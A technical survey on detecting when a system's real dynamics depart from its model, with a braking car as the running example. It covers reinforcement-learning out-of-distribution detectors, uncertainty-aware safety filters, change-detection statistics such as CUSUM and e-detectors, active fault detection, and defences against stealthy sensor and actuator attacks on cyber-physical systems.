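*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced an early benchmark built from seven simulated control tasks. Four kinds of change corrupted the sensors, and four changed the dynamics through wind from either side, altered gravity or altered body parts and engine power. The benchmark left out changes that made the controller fail at once, since those are easy to detect. The paper's main detector averaged the prediction errors of samples from five recurrent networks, so it did not use disagreement among them.

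With one-step predictions, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.98 for corrupted sensors in six of the seven tasks, but only 0.78 to 0.87 for changed dynamics. Using five networks instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08, averaged over all the changes. The average delay for changed dynamics was 2.6 to 6.7 steps, but the detector also raised alarms at 7% to 16% of normal steps. A detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would take about ten steps on average to raise one after a change, so these short delays are less impressive than they look. Danesh and Fern called for false-alarm rates orders of magnitude lower.

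*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) reports that PEDM beat the earlier detectors on almost all of Haider and colleagues' new tests with changed dynamics, such as different gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues then tested PEDM themselves on minor and severe versions of five changes, including scaled commands, heavier or lighter bodies and an outside force. They added up the scores over time and set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of normal episodes would trigger it.

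On a cart-pole balancing task, this alarm caught severe changes within 1 to 3 steps but took 76 to 200 steps for minor ones, where 200 means it usually missed them. On a simulated robot arm, the scores had an AUROC of at least 0.95 for four of the five severe changes, yet the alarm took 53 to 201 steps. A detector can have a high AUROC and still be slow to raise an alarm, because AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold.

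Nasvytis and colleagues also tested a change that barely affects one-step errors. They kept random disturbances to the state the same size but made them correlated over time, as if bumps pushed the car the same way for several steps instead of back and forth. PEDM's average AUROC was 0.57. Their detector, DEXTER, which computes statistics over the last ten states, scored higher in 11 of 12 such settings, but PEDM was better at detecting severe changes to commands and forces.

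These results are now mostly of historical interest, partly because later work changed how researchers measure success. Scores often drift during a normal episode, so comparing scores before and after a change can reward a detector for noticing the time. *OOD-RL-Bench* compares each score with the one from an unchanged run at the same time step. Under this comparison, the AUROC of a detector based on how quickly nearby trajectories diverge fell from 0.90 to 0.54. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander with nine kinds of change. PEDM averaged 0.87 and ensemble disagreement 0.72. PEDM was also the best of the eight on the three direct changes to the dynamics:

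| Change to the lander's movements | AUROC of PEDM | False alarms when it catches 95% of changed steps | Average delay, out of at most 334 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger by a constant factor | 0.93 | 17% | 297 |
| Larger by a factor that grows over 200 steps | 0.87 | 49% | 326 |
| Larger only while the main engine fires | 0.64 | 88% | 334 (no alarm) |

The delays are long because the alarm threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. A detector based on rolling statistics that used a lower percentile as its threshold caught the first change after 27 steps, with an AUROC of 0.90. PEDM also detected larger changes better, with an AUROC of 0.61 when the lander's movements were 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when they were 2.2 times as large.

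*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up, tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Ensemble disagreement reached 0.864, the prediction error of a single network 0.911 and PEDM 0.917. Comparing predictions with the outcome therefore helped more than adding networks. The headline results provide little evidence about changed physics, because they cover only three kinds of sensor corruption and a stuck actuator. The study included only changes that could be controlled reliably in all six environments. Scaling the movements, for example, made the simulation unstable for the three walking and running robots.

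The best detector in that study, with an AUROC of 0.958, compares how well one network predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous state. A version with only the forward network did not differ significantly in AUROC and raised alarms sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend the simpler version. The largest gain they measured came from averaging the last 20 scores, which added 0.040 at the middle severity level.

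### Safety filters that avoid unfamiliar predictions

Disagreement is more useful for choosing actions than for detecting changed dynamics, because a filter can compute it before the machine moves. Seo and colleagues use it in a safety filter for robots that see through cameras. Their *world model* compresses images into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action changes that state. The filter learns from these predictions from which states the robot can still avoid failure, and overrides actions that would take it out of those states.

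The filter can fail when the model's predictions are wrong. In one simulation, the training images never showed a car entering a certain forbidden region. Given actions that led into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position. The predicted state resembled the training data, so checking that state alone would miss the error. The check has to consider the current state and action together.

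Seo and colleagues therefore treat unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train an ensemble to predict the next latent state and compute the divergence u of its predictions. The filter's safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) },

where ℓ(z) is the margin to known failures in latent state z, ε is a threshold and κ is a scaling constant. The margin is negative if the robot fails in a known way or if u exceeds ε. The filter plans ahead with this margin, so it can steer away several steps before the predictions become unreliable.

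In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and high divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and high variance among predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% |

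The variance-based filter had slightly fewer failures than the divergence-based one but left far more tasks unfinished, which Seo and colleagues attribute to its not distinguishing noise from lack of data. The divergence-based filter still intervened at 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the filter that covered only known failures. When the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a real Jenga tower, the tower fell less often with the divergence-based filter than with the one for known failures only.

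This filter would not protect a car on ice, because Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances appear during operation, and a frozen road violates that assumption. The filter can even favour the wrong action, full braking at 20 m/s, because that action is familiar and so counts as predictable.

### What calibration can and cannot add

An ensemble's disagreement carries no guarantee because it need not reflect the size of the error. The networks share their training data and usually their design, so they can make the same mistake. Suppose all the training data come from braking commands u of up to 0.5, where each step lowers the speed by 0.7·u. All three networks may extrapolate this line to full braking (u = 1) and predict a drop of 0.70. If the tyres start to slide and the real drop is 0.50, the networks agree perfectly but are all wrong by 0.20, even though full braking was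 not in their training data.

Calibration can limit false alarms. Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal calibration on whole recorded trajectories, because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other. For a new trajectory from the same source, the guarantee has the form "with probability at least 90%, at most 5% of the transitions exceed ε". The engineer chooses both percentages. A 5% limit would still allow 300 flagged steps in a ten-minute drive at ten steps per second.

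The choice of threshold strongly affects how many unsafe states the filter detects. In a simulated driving task with a known correct answer, the calibrated filter detected 95% of the unsafe states. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

Calibration on normal data cannot limit missed detections, because the data contain no examples of what the detector might miss. The models disagree by the same amount on ice as on a dry road, so no threshold can separate the two. Seo and colleagues point out that predictions can be inaccurate even for familiar transitions. They claim a statistical assurance only for the detector, not for the complete filter.

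A stronger guarantee would need a bound such as "the error never exceeds β times the disagreement". Like the calibration assumption behind Gaussian-process shields, such a bound can be tested only on inputs the system has tried. A change in the dynamics can also break the bound for those inputs.

Prediction errors offer more to calibrate than disagreement among models does, because they depend on the observed outcome. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) combines a learned transition model with conformal guarantees. An engineer can also feed prediction errors into a betting test. Disagreement alone cannot serve as evidence in a test of the dynamics, because it would have the same value whatever the system did next.

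## How quickly a mismatch can be detected

A monitor that compares predictions with outcomes needs time to raise an alarm, and a car at 20 m/s travels 2 m in each 0.1 s time step. The delay depends on the noise, the controller's actions and how many false alarms the engineer accepts. The engineer can sometimes guarantee detection within a fixed number of steps if the disturbance has a hard bound, but can only estimate the average delay if the noise is random and unbounded.

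### Certain detection within T steps

Harirchi and Ozay call a fault *T-detectable* if no sequence of T consecutive inputs and measurements is possible under both the healthy and the faulty model. Any T consecutive samples from the faulty system are then inconsistent with the healthy model, so the detection delay is at most T samples.

For the braking car, one step is certain to reveal ice if u exceeds 1/3, because the largest possible speed drop on ice, 0.3·u + 0.05, is then smaller than the smallest possible drop on a dry road, 0.6·u − 0.05. The limit is the same for the residual threshold that widens with u.

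The monitor never detects the ice at u = 0, and at u = 0.1 detection depends on chance. At u = 0.1, the drop on ice lies between −0.02 and 0.08, and the dry set allows drops from 0.01 to 0.13. If the disturbance is uniformly distributed, an icy step produces a drop below 0.01 with probability 0.3. The monitor then takes 3.3 steps on average to detect the ice, and about 1% of the time it takes more than 13.

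Waiting longer at u = 0.1 makes a missed detection less likely but cannot rule it out. For example, if the icy road climbs at 3%, gravity removes another 0.03 m/s per step. Without other disturbances, the speed then drops by 0.06 m/s at every step, the same drop that θ = 6 predicts on a level road.

Longer records help more when the errors come from the sensor, because those errors do not add up from step to step. Suppose there is no disturbance and each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s. At u = 0.1, the dry and icy predictions move apart by at least 0.03 m/s per step. Sensor errors can hide a gap of up to 0.20 m/s, with 0.05 at the start and 0.05 at the end under each model. After seven steps the gap is at least 0.21 m/s, so eight readings are always enough.

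To find T, Harirchi and Ozay search by computer for a record of T samples that both the healthy and the faulty model could have produced. They increase T by one until no such record exists, which may never happen. For two affine models without noise, inputs or limits on the state, they prove that checking records of 2n + 1 samples is enough to tell whether the search will end, where n is the number of states. If the models share a record of that length, they share records of every length. They describe the general problem, with switching and constraints, as notoriously hard.

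The choice of sensors can matter more than the monitoring method. In the simulated building with a stuck valve, sensors on all four rooms and both concrete slabs gave T = 6 with noise, or half an hour of data. The main example, apparently with the same sensors and noise, gives T = 8. Sensors on two rooms and the slab next to the faulty valve gave T = 7. With sensors on the four rooms but neither slab, T was above 100, or more than eight hours. Without noise or uncertainty, T was 1 or 2 in every case.

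The definition covers all permitted inputs, so ice is not T-detectable for a car that may cruise indefinitely. Harirchi and Ozay therefore define *weak detectability*, which guarantees detection only if the faulty system meets a specified condition. In one variant of the building example, the second valve closes properly but opens only halfway, so the fault has no effect while that pump is off. T is 8 if the pump runs at least once. In their simulation, the pump stayed off for 30 samples, and the monitor detected the fault at sample 31, when the pump first ran. For the car, the corresponding condition is one step with u above 1/3.

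The guarantee also assumes that the fault lasts. The car crosses a 10 m patch of ice in five steps, too few to collect the eight readings needed in the sensor example.

### Evidence per step under random noise

If the disturbance is Gaussian, no speed drop is impossible, and a monitor has to accumulate evidence. For a betting monitor, the delay is about log(1/α) divided by the average growth per step of the logarithm of its wealth. The fastest possible growth is the *relative entropy*, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

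D(q‖p) = Σ q(x)·log(q(x)/p(x)).

Here q is the real distribution of the next outcome and p is the model's. The relative entropy is the average of log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For a set of models, the relevant value is the smallest relative entropy among its members, because the evidence has to rule out every member.

For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by δ, the relative entropy D is δ²/(2σ²). Suppose the car brakes at u = 0.1 on ice and σ is 0.025 m/s. The closest dry model, θ = 6, predicts a drop that is 0.03 m/s too large, so D = 0.03²/(2 × 0.025²) = 0.72. With α = 5%, log(1/α) is 3.0, so the delay is about 3.0/0.72 ≈ 4.2 steps.

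No test with the same false-alarm level α can have a shorter average delay if it is certain to raise an alarm on ice eventually. The alarm has probability 1 on ice and at most α on a dry road, so the relative entropy between the two distributions of the record up to the alarm is at least log(1/α). This relative entropy equals D times the average delay, so the average delay is at least log(1/α)/D.

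For the car, D equals 72·u², so halving the brake command quadruples the delay. With uniform noise, halving it only doubles the delay, because the chance of detection per step is 3·u. The relative entropy is infinite under uniform noise, since some speed drops on ice are impossible on a dry road. The other drops on ice are equally probable under θ = 3 and θ = 6 and provide no evidence, so the whole delay is the wait for a drop that is impossible on a dry road. A similar contrast in scaling explains why consistency sets shrink faster than least-squares intervals.

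### When the change comes partway through

These delays assume that the test starts when the mismatch does. If it starts earlier, a fixed bet loses wealth before the change, as in the windy corridor. If the car first brakes at u = 0.1 for ten seconds on a dry road with θ = 7, a bet on θ = 3 against θ = 6 lowers the logarithm of the wealth by about 120. The alarm then comes about 171 steps after the road freezes, instead of four.

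A monitor that learns its bets avoids most of this loss, but its estimate can be slow to change. Suppose the monitor in the corridor estimates the success rate from the whole record, and the wind starts after 100 calm steps. The true rate rises from 0.75 to 0.95, but the estimate takes about 100 more steps to exceed the model's upper limit of 0.85. Until then, the monitor does not bet because its estimate lies inside the model set.

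The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954. His *CUSUM* procedure updates a score M by the rule

M(n) = L(n)·max{M(n−1), 1},

where L(n) is the probability of the latest observation after the change divided by its probability before the change. Whenever the score falls below 1, the next step starts again from 1, so a long normal period cannot build up a debt. After the ten dry seconds, CUSUM needs about four icy steps to reach a score of 20.

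With restarts, a threshold of 20 no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Each restart gives CUSUM another chance to raise one, so over an unlimited drive it eventually will. Statisticians therefore measure its *average run length*, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing changes.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) reviews what theorists have proved about this trade-off. Lorden's 1971 criterion is the average delay in the worst case over all change times and all records before the change. Lorden showed that if the average run length must be at least A, then for large A no procedure can have a worst-case delay much below log(A)/D. CUSUM reaches this limit, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion for any required run length. Both results require independent observations and known distributions before and after the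 change. The braking car fails the first condition if its controller keeps varying u in response to the speed, and the second if the new grip is unknown.

### Detecting changes without a full model

An *e-detector* keeps the false-alarm guarantee without those conditions. Shin and colleagues define it as a non-negative score M with

E[M(τ)] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for stopping, as long as no change has occurred. To build one, the monitor starts a new betting test with a stake of 1 at every step and adds up the wealth of all the tests. By step τ it has staked τ units, and fair bets return no more than the stakes on average. If the alarm comes when the score reaches A, then E[τ] ≥ E[M(τ)] ≥ A, so the average run length is at least A. Taking the largest wealth instead of the sum also gives an e-detector, with CUSUM as a special case.

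Shin and colleagues applied their method to the points margin of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that the margin stayed within 80 points and averaged at most −1 before the change. They required an average run length of at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, and the alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

The same idea helps an engineer who doesn't fully trust the car's disturbance bound and assumes only that the disturbance averages zero and stays within ±0.10, although it is actually uniform within ±0.05. At u = 0.1, no drop in speed on ice can contradict the dry set under this looser bound. The engineer can instead use an e-detector to bet that the speed exceeds the prediction of θ = 6, with payoff 1 + 8·z, where z is the excess in m/s. This bet is fair for the whole dry set, and on ice the logarithm of the wealth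 grows by about 0.20 per step. With an average run length of at least an hour, or 36,000 steps, the alarm comes after about 53 steps.

Shin and colleagues recommend the sum over the maximum if both use the same threshold, because the sum never raises an alarm later than the maximum does. But when the car cruises without braking, every payoff is 1 and the sum grows by 1 per step, so after an hour it raises an alarm with no evidence of a mismatch. The engineer can avoid this by counting only braking steps or by using the maximum.

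The next table shows how the false-alarm guarantee affects the delay for a car braking gently on ice, with Gaussian disturbances. The delays are first-order estimates.

| Guarantee | Evidence needed (log of the wealth) | Steps at u = 0.1 | Steps at u = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the test starts as the road freezes | 3.0 | 4 | 17 |
| At least an hour on average before a false alarm | 10.5 | 15 | 58 |
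| At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first hour | 13.5 | 19 | 75 |
| At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, if the road freezes after an hour | 18.9 | 26 | 105 |

The third guarantee uses the fact that an e-detector with threshold A has at most an m/A chance of a false alarm in its first m steps. The last guarantee requires the monitor to divide a total stake of 1 among all possible starting times, so tests that start later begin with less. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, choose stakes that make the extra delay grow only with the logarithm of the time of the change. Under their theory, not knowing the noise level also slows detection. If the standard deviation could be anything, the evidence per step at u = 0.1 falls from 0.72 to 0.45, and the delay for an average run length of an hour rises from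 about 15 steps to 24. With a long enough record before the change, a monitor can learn the standard deviation and avoid this slowdown.

Saha and Ramdas also drop the requirement to say in advance which distributions are normal. Their detector looks for any change from earlier data. It would detect a road freezing during the drive, but not a road that was icy from the start, even though the dry-road model is wrong from the first step.

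### Choosing actions that reveal the mismatch

An engineer can have the controller brake briefly as a test instead of waiting for it to brake. Control engineers call this *active fault detection*. Harirchi and Ozay describe a method published by Scott, Findeisen, Braatz and Raimondo in 2014. It computes an input that is guaranteed to separate a healthy model from faulty ones. For a linear model with bounded noise, the possible outputs can be enclosed in a zonotope. The inputs move its centre but do not change its shape, so the computer looks for the smallest inputs that push the different models' zonotopes apart. This is a mixed-integer problem because the computer must choose among several directions in which the zonotopes can separate. Simpler zonotopes make the calculation faster but may require larger inputs than necessary. A later version by Raimondo and colleagues uses measurements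 taken during the test to improve the remaining inputs. *ZETA* (2025), a software library for zonotope calculations, includes a method of this kind for linear systems.

With the bounded disturbance, one step just above u = 1/3 can distinguish θ = 6 from θ = 3. With sensor errors only, the brake commands have to add up to more than 2/3, so one step at u = 0.67 is enough, as are seven steps at u = 0.1. The sum of the squared commands is about six times smaller for the seven gentle steps, but they take 0.7 seconds instead of 0.1.

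A probe slows the car, makes the ride less comfortable and wears the brakes. On a dry road with θ = 7, one step at u = 0.34 lowers the speed by 0.24 m/s, which the engine then has to restore. If the car probes once a second, it can travel about 20 m on ice before the next probe. Probing twice as often halves that distance and doubles the lost speed, discomfort and brake wear.

With Gaussian noise, short, firm probes also reduce speed less than long, gentle ones. On a dry road, collecting the evidence for an average run length of an hour takes about 58 steps at u = 0.05 and lowers the speed by 2 m/s. At u = 0.2, it takes about four steps and lowers the speed by 0.5 m/s.

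Some mismatches are too small for any probe to reveal with certainty. If θ is 5.5, full braking lowers the speed by 0.50 to 0.60 m/s, and the dry set allows any drop of at least 0.55 m/s. With uniform noise, each full-braking step has a 50% chance of revealing the mismatch.

A probe can also cause the accident it is meant to help prevent. In a bend, braking and steering share the same grip, so a firm touch of the brakes that is harmless on a dry road can make the car slide on ice. Even on a dry road, braking without warning is dangerous if another car is following closely.

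A probe's safety has to be checked against a wider set of models than the one being tested, because that set may be wrong. Lu and Cannon's adaptive controller adds random inputs only if its plan stays within the constraints for every model in its set. With the set [6, 8], that check would cover only dry roads, even if the car were on ice. A wider set such as [3, 8] would include the mismatch the probe is meant to detect. If the probe fails the check against the wider set, the car has to slow down or wait for a straight stretch before testing the road.

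## Mismatches that leave no trace in the measurements

Some mismatches never show up in the measurements, unlike ice, which a firm touch of the brakes reveals because the speed then changes in a way that no dry-road model allows. A monitor computes its alarm from recorded inputs and measurements, so if the altered system and the assumed one can both produce the same record, the monitor gives the same result for both. With random noise, if each record has the same probability under both systems, the chance of an alarm on the altered system equals the false-alarm probability, and neither a longer record nor a better test helps.

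*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) defines undetectable faults and attacks for linear systems without noise. It represents each as an unknown signal added to the dynamics or to the measurements. The signal is undetectable if the system could have produced the same measurements without it, from some other starting state.

Suppose the car's speed sensor has always read 2 m/s too low. The brake model predicts only changes in speed, so a car that starts at 20 m/s produces the same measurements as a car that starts at 18 m/s with a correct sensor. The safety filter therefore keeps 29 m of stopping distance instead of 36 m. If it starts braking at 29 m, the car can hit the obstacle at almost 9 m/s in the worst case.

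### Causes that involve no attacker

Ordinary failures fit the same description. Pasqualetti and colleagues list power line outages, leaks in water networks, and failed pumps and sensors. Three features of a system can hide such failures.

Some states have no sensor. Suppose nothing measures the temperature of the car's brake fluid, which boils above 200 degrees and then destroys most of the braking strength. The speed record is the same at 50 degrees as at 190, so the monitor can't detect when the fluid is one hard stop away from boiling.

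Feedback can also hide a fault if the monitor doesn't record brake pressure. Suppose the controller only requests a deceleration, and a separate brake unit adjusts the pressure until the car achieves it. If the monitor records only requests and speeds, roads with θ = 7 and θ = 5 give the same record for every request up to 5 m/s². The difference appears only when the controller requests more than that, probably in an emergency.

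Finally, an error can be smaller than the noise bound. Suppose θ is 5.9, just outside the dry set [6, 8], and the real disturbance never exceeds ±0.04 m/s, although the engineer allowed for ±0.05. Full-braking drops then lie between 0.55 and 0.63 m/s, and the dry set allows 0.55 to 0.85, so the measurements never trigger an alarm. This error is harmless because the worst-case deceleration is still 5.5 m/s².

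The last example follows a general rule. If the sensors measure the whole state exactly, and the monitor uses the same model set and disturbance bound as the filter, then the safety proof covers every transition that raises no alarm. So the system stays in its assumed safe set until an alarm, but the transition that raises the alarm may come too late for the car to stop. The rule fails if sensors are missing or wrong, because the recorded state is then not the real one.

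### False readings that look like a real state

Attackers can falsify readings. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes the case of Stuxnet, a computer worm that in 2010 made centrifuges in an Iranian uranium enrichment plant spin fast enough to tear themselves apart. Meanwhile, the worm replayed 21 seconds of earlier sensor values in a loop, so the control room saw normal operation.

If false readings match those of another possible state, and change over time as that state would, an observer's estimate follows that state and the residual stays as small as usual. A monitor that only compares sensors at a single moment misses even more. If two speed sensors both drop to 2 m/s below the true speed within a tenth of a second, they still agree, so this monitor raises no alarm. A monitor that uses the dynamics does, because an ordinary car cannot brake that hard.

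Pasqualetti and colleagues give an exact condition. In discrete time, an undetectable signal exists if and only if the equations

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·a(t), 0 = C·x(t) + D·a(t)

have a solution that starts from a non-zero x. Here x is the gap between the real state and the apparent one, a is the added signal, and B and D specify which parts of the dynamics and which sensors it can alter. The second equation requires the gap to cancel out of every measurement. Engineers can check this by looking for a number z, a non-zero vector x and a vector g with (z·I − A)·x = B·g and C·x + D·g = 0. Such a z is an *invariant zero*. The hidden gap grows if |z| is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

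If only the car's speed sensor can be wrong, the equations give z = 1, so the only error that stays hidden is a constant offset. Adding a reliable position sensor exposes that offset, because the hidden gap must then be zero in position at every step, which forces it to be zero in speed too. An offset of 2 m/s shows up as a 20 cm discrepancy in position after one step. A constant offset in the position sensor would still be undetectable, because the model predicts only changes in position.

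Test signals do not remove this limit. In a linear system, the response to a test signal adds to the rest of the output, so it is the same with or without the hidden signal and cannot reveal it. Probing the brakes works on ice because lost grip scales down the effect of the brake command, and the grip does not change in a way that masks the probe. The theorem covers the worst case, in which the added signal can take any form.

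Identifying which components were altered is harder than detecting that something is wrong. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that some set of k altered components is impossible to identify if and only if some set of at most 2k is impossible to detect. Ruling this out directly means checking every group of 2k components, which is about 1.2 billion groups for k = 3 and a system with 100 states and sensors in total.

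### Harm from signals that are hard to detect

Noise can make a mismatch hard to detect without making it undetectable. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) measures how well an attack hides, without assuming a particular detector, in linear systems with Gaussian noise where an attacker replaces the commands to the actuators. An attack is *strictly stealthy* if no detector does better than random guessing. It is *ε-stealthy* if the false-alarm probability of any detector that reliably catches it shrinks no faster than e^(−ε·k) over k steps. For measurements whose long-run averages converge, this is equivalent to a relative entropy of at most ε per step between the measurements with and without the attack.

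The relative entropy per step also determines the shortest possible detection delay, so ε translates directly into time. Bai and colleagues prove that it also limits the damage, which they measure as the average squared error of the Kalman filter's predictions relative to the normal variance of the residuals. With N sensors, an ε-stealthy attack can add at most

N·(δ − 1), where δ is the larger solution of δ = 1 + 2ε/N + log δ.

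For one sensor, a false-alarm level of 5% and ten steps per second, the formula gives these values:

| Relative entropy per step (ε) | Shortest average time to an alarm | Largest added error, relative to normal residual variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 minutes | 6% |
| 0.01 | 30 seconds | 21% |
| 0.1 | 3 seconds | 77% |
| 1 | 0.3 seconds | 350% |

For small ε, the added error is about 2·√ε, and it is zero at ε = 0. An attack that stays hidden a hundred times longer therefore adds only about a tenth as much error per step. The bound is exact when the inputs can steer every output independently. Keeping the measurements secret doesn't lower the bound, because an attacker can reach it knowing only the intended commands.

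These results concern altered commands in systems with no invariant zeros, so they do not cover the speed sensor with a constant offset. They also bound a long-run average, so an error could be concentrated in the few seconds when the car approaches an obstacle. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) derives related formulas for linear Gaussian systems from the power spectra of the signals.

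*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) studies controllers that rely on a learned perception component. It notes that evidence can still accumulate under a per-step limit on relative entropy, so a monitor may eventually detect an ε-stealthy attack. It therefore limits the total relative entropy over the run. If that total is 0.01, the chance of detection is at most 10 percentage points above the false-alarm probability, however long the monitor runs.

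### Computing the worst harm below the threshold

Engineers can also calculate how much harm could occur without triggering their detector. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assume an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and who never triggers the alarm. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so they compare detectors by the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause and by the average time between false alarms.

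In the car, a residual threshold of 0.10 m/s gives about 2.3 false alarms per hour, but it lets a false speed reading drift by up to 0.10 m/s per step, or 3 m/s in three seconds. A CUSUM-style running sum subtracts an allowance of 0.03 m/s from the size of each residual and raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.15 m/s. It gives no more false alarms and limits the drift to about 1 m/s in the same time. At a true speed of 20 m/s, the filter then underestimates the stopping distance by at most about 4 m, instead of 10 m.

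Urbina and colleagues found the same advantage for tests with memory in a room-sized water treatment plant, where one tank overflows if its level sensor reads 0.3 m too low when the tank is nearly full. A single-step test prevented the overflow only with a threshold so low that false alarms were frequent, while a running-sum test prevented it with an average of one false alarm every 170 minutes. Tests with memory also did better on data from a working water facility with more than 100 controllers, and a model that used the correlation between two signals allowed smaller deviations than separate models of each.

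A better model also delayed the damage, though it did not prevent it. In another stage of the plant, the water damages the filter membranes if its pH falls below 5. An undetected attack could push the pH that low in less than three minutes with a linear model, but needed more than five with the most detailed nonlinear model.

The effect of a hidden attack also depends on the controller. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues let the attacker alter actuator commands that the monitor could not observe. A controller that reacted only to the current frequency error left a lasting deviation from 60 Hz. One that also reacted to the accumulated error brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, and the attack could stay hidden only if it decayed to zero. The temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can cause irreparable damage to generators. Reacting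 to the accumulated error did not help against falsified sensor readings, because the controller was then correcting the wrong frequency.

All these bounds assume that the attacker controls only part of the system. An attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can keep the residuals at their normal size while driving the real state anywhere.

### Secret signals in the inputs

In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed a defence against replayed data that is now called *physical watermarking*. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. Replayed measurements then contain the system's response to an old signal instead of the current one.

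Suppose the car varies its brake command around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. On a road with θ = 7, this adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.035 m/s to the speed changes. If the speed readings are a replay, they contain responses to earlier brake variations that don't match the current ones, and the standard deviation of the residual rises from 0.025 to about 0.055 m/s. A test with a 5% false-alarm level needs about three steps to detect this increase.

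Adding a watermark signal makes control less precise. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues simulated four connected water tanks in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* and tested watermarks that raised the control cost by 10% to 100%. Their main example used a 30% increase and a 5% false-alarm probability. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends watermarking to nonlinear systems and bounds how far the watermark can push the output from its normal course. To simplify the design, it ignores how estimation errors affect this deviation.

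Watermarking works only if the attacker can't observe the commands. *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks* shows that an attacker who knows the dynamics can also defeat Mo and Sinopoli's detector. This agrees with the theorem on test signals, which implies that a replay is not the worst case. Satchidanandan and Kumar's *Secure Control of Networked Cyber-Physical Systems* gives a stronger guarantee for linear systems with one input and one output. If the actuator is trustworthy and adds a random signal that the sensor doesn't know, a malicious sensor can't distort its readings significantly without detection.

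### Redundant and trusted sensors

Extra sensors can reveal the true state as well as the presence of an error. Suppose three speed sensors read 20, 20 and 17 m/s. The speed is 20 if at most one sensor is wrong, but it could be 17 if two may be wrong.

*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) calls a system *k-sparse observable* if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any k are removed. Without noise, the exact state is recoverable despite k corrupted sensors if and only if the system is 2k-sparse observable. The condition uses 2k because two different states can fit the same readings if a different set of k sensors is assumed to be corrupted in each case. *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014) concludes that recovery is impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. *Securing State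 Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the condition to corrupted actuators and shows that identifying the attack and recovering the state have the same requirements.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) notes that checking the condition means testing every combination of removed sensors. If four of 20 sensors may be corrupted, there are 125,970 ways to remove eight.

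The bound on the number of corrupted sensors assumes that no single cause will corrupt more sensors than the bound allows. If all four wheels of a car lock on ice, for example, its four wheel-speed sensors all read zero while the car slides at 20 m/s. A majority vote then accepts the wrong speed while the brake model is also wrong.

A sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar or satellite positioning, doesn't share this failure. Encrypting and authenticating measurements also helps protect them, but Weerakkody and colleagues point out that this doesn't stop physical tampering, such as heating a temperature sensor. They propose adding a subsystem, with its own sensors, whose dynamics change according to a secret random sequence. In their simulation, an attacker who knew the sequence could alter the water levels without leaving any trace, while one who knew only its statistics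 was easy to detect.

Even occasional trusted measurements limit the harm. If the car checks its speed against an accurate independent sensor once a second, the running-sum test allows a hidden error of at most 0.45 m/s between checks. At 20 m/s, the filter then underestimates the stopping distance by less than 2 m.

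## Keeping enough margin to react in time

An alarm helps only if it comes while the system can still avoid harm. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback keeps the system safe under every model the fallback allows for. If the system leaves this set before the alarm, the fallback may be unable to keep it safe, however short the detection delay was.

### The braking car at 20 m/s

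In the worst case, the car needs 36.4 m to stop on a dry road and 80 m on ice. If a filter using the dry model set waits to brake until 36.4 m remain on an icy road, the alarm comes 0.1 seconds later but makes no difference, because the brakes are already fully on. The car hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 3 × 36.4), or about 13.5 m/s, and in the worst case at 14.8 m/s.

A faster monitor would not help, because the car left the recoverable set when the gap fell below 80 m, more than two seconds before it braked. If the car instead makes one firm probe, with u just above 1/3, when 82 m remain, the probe is certain to reveal ice. The car travels at most 2 m during the probe, which leaves the 80 m it needs to stop.

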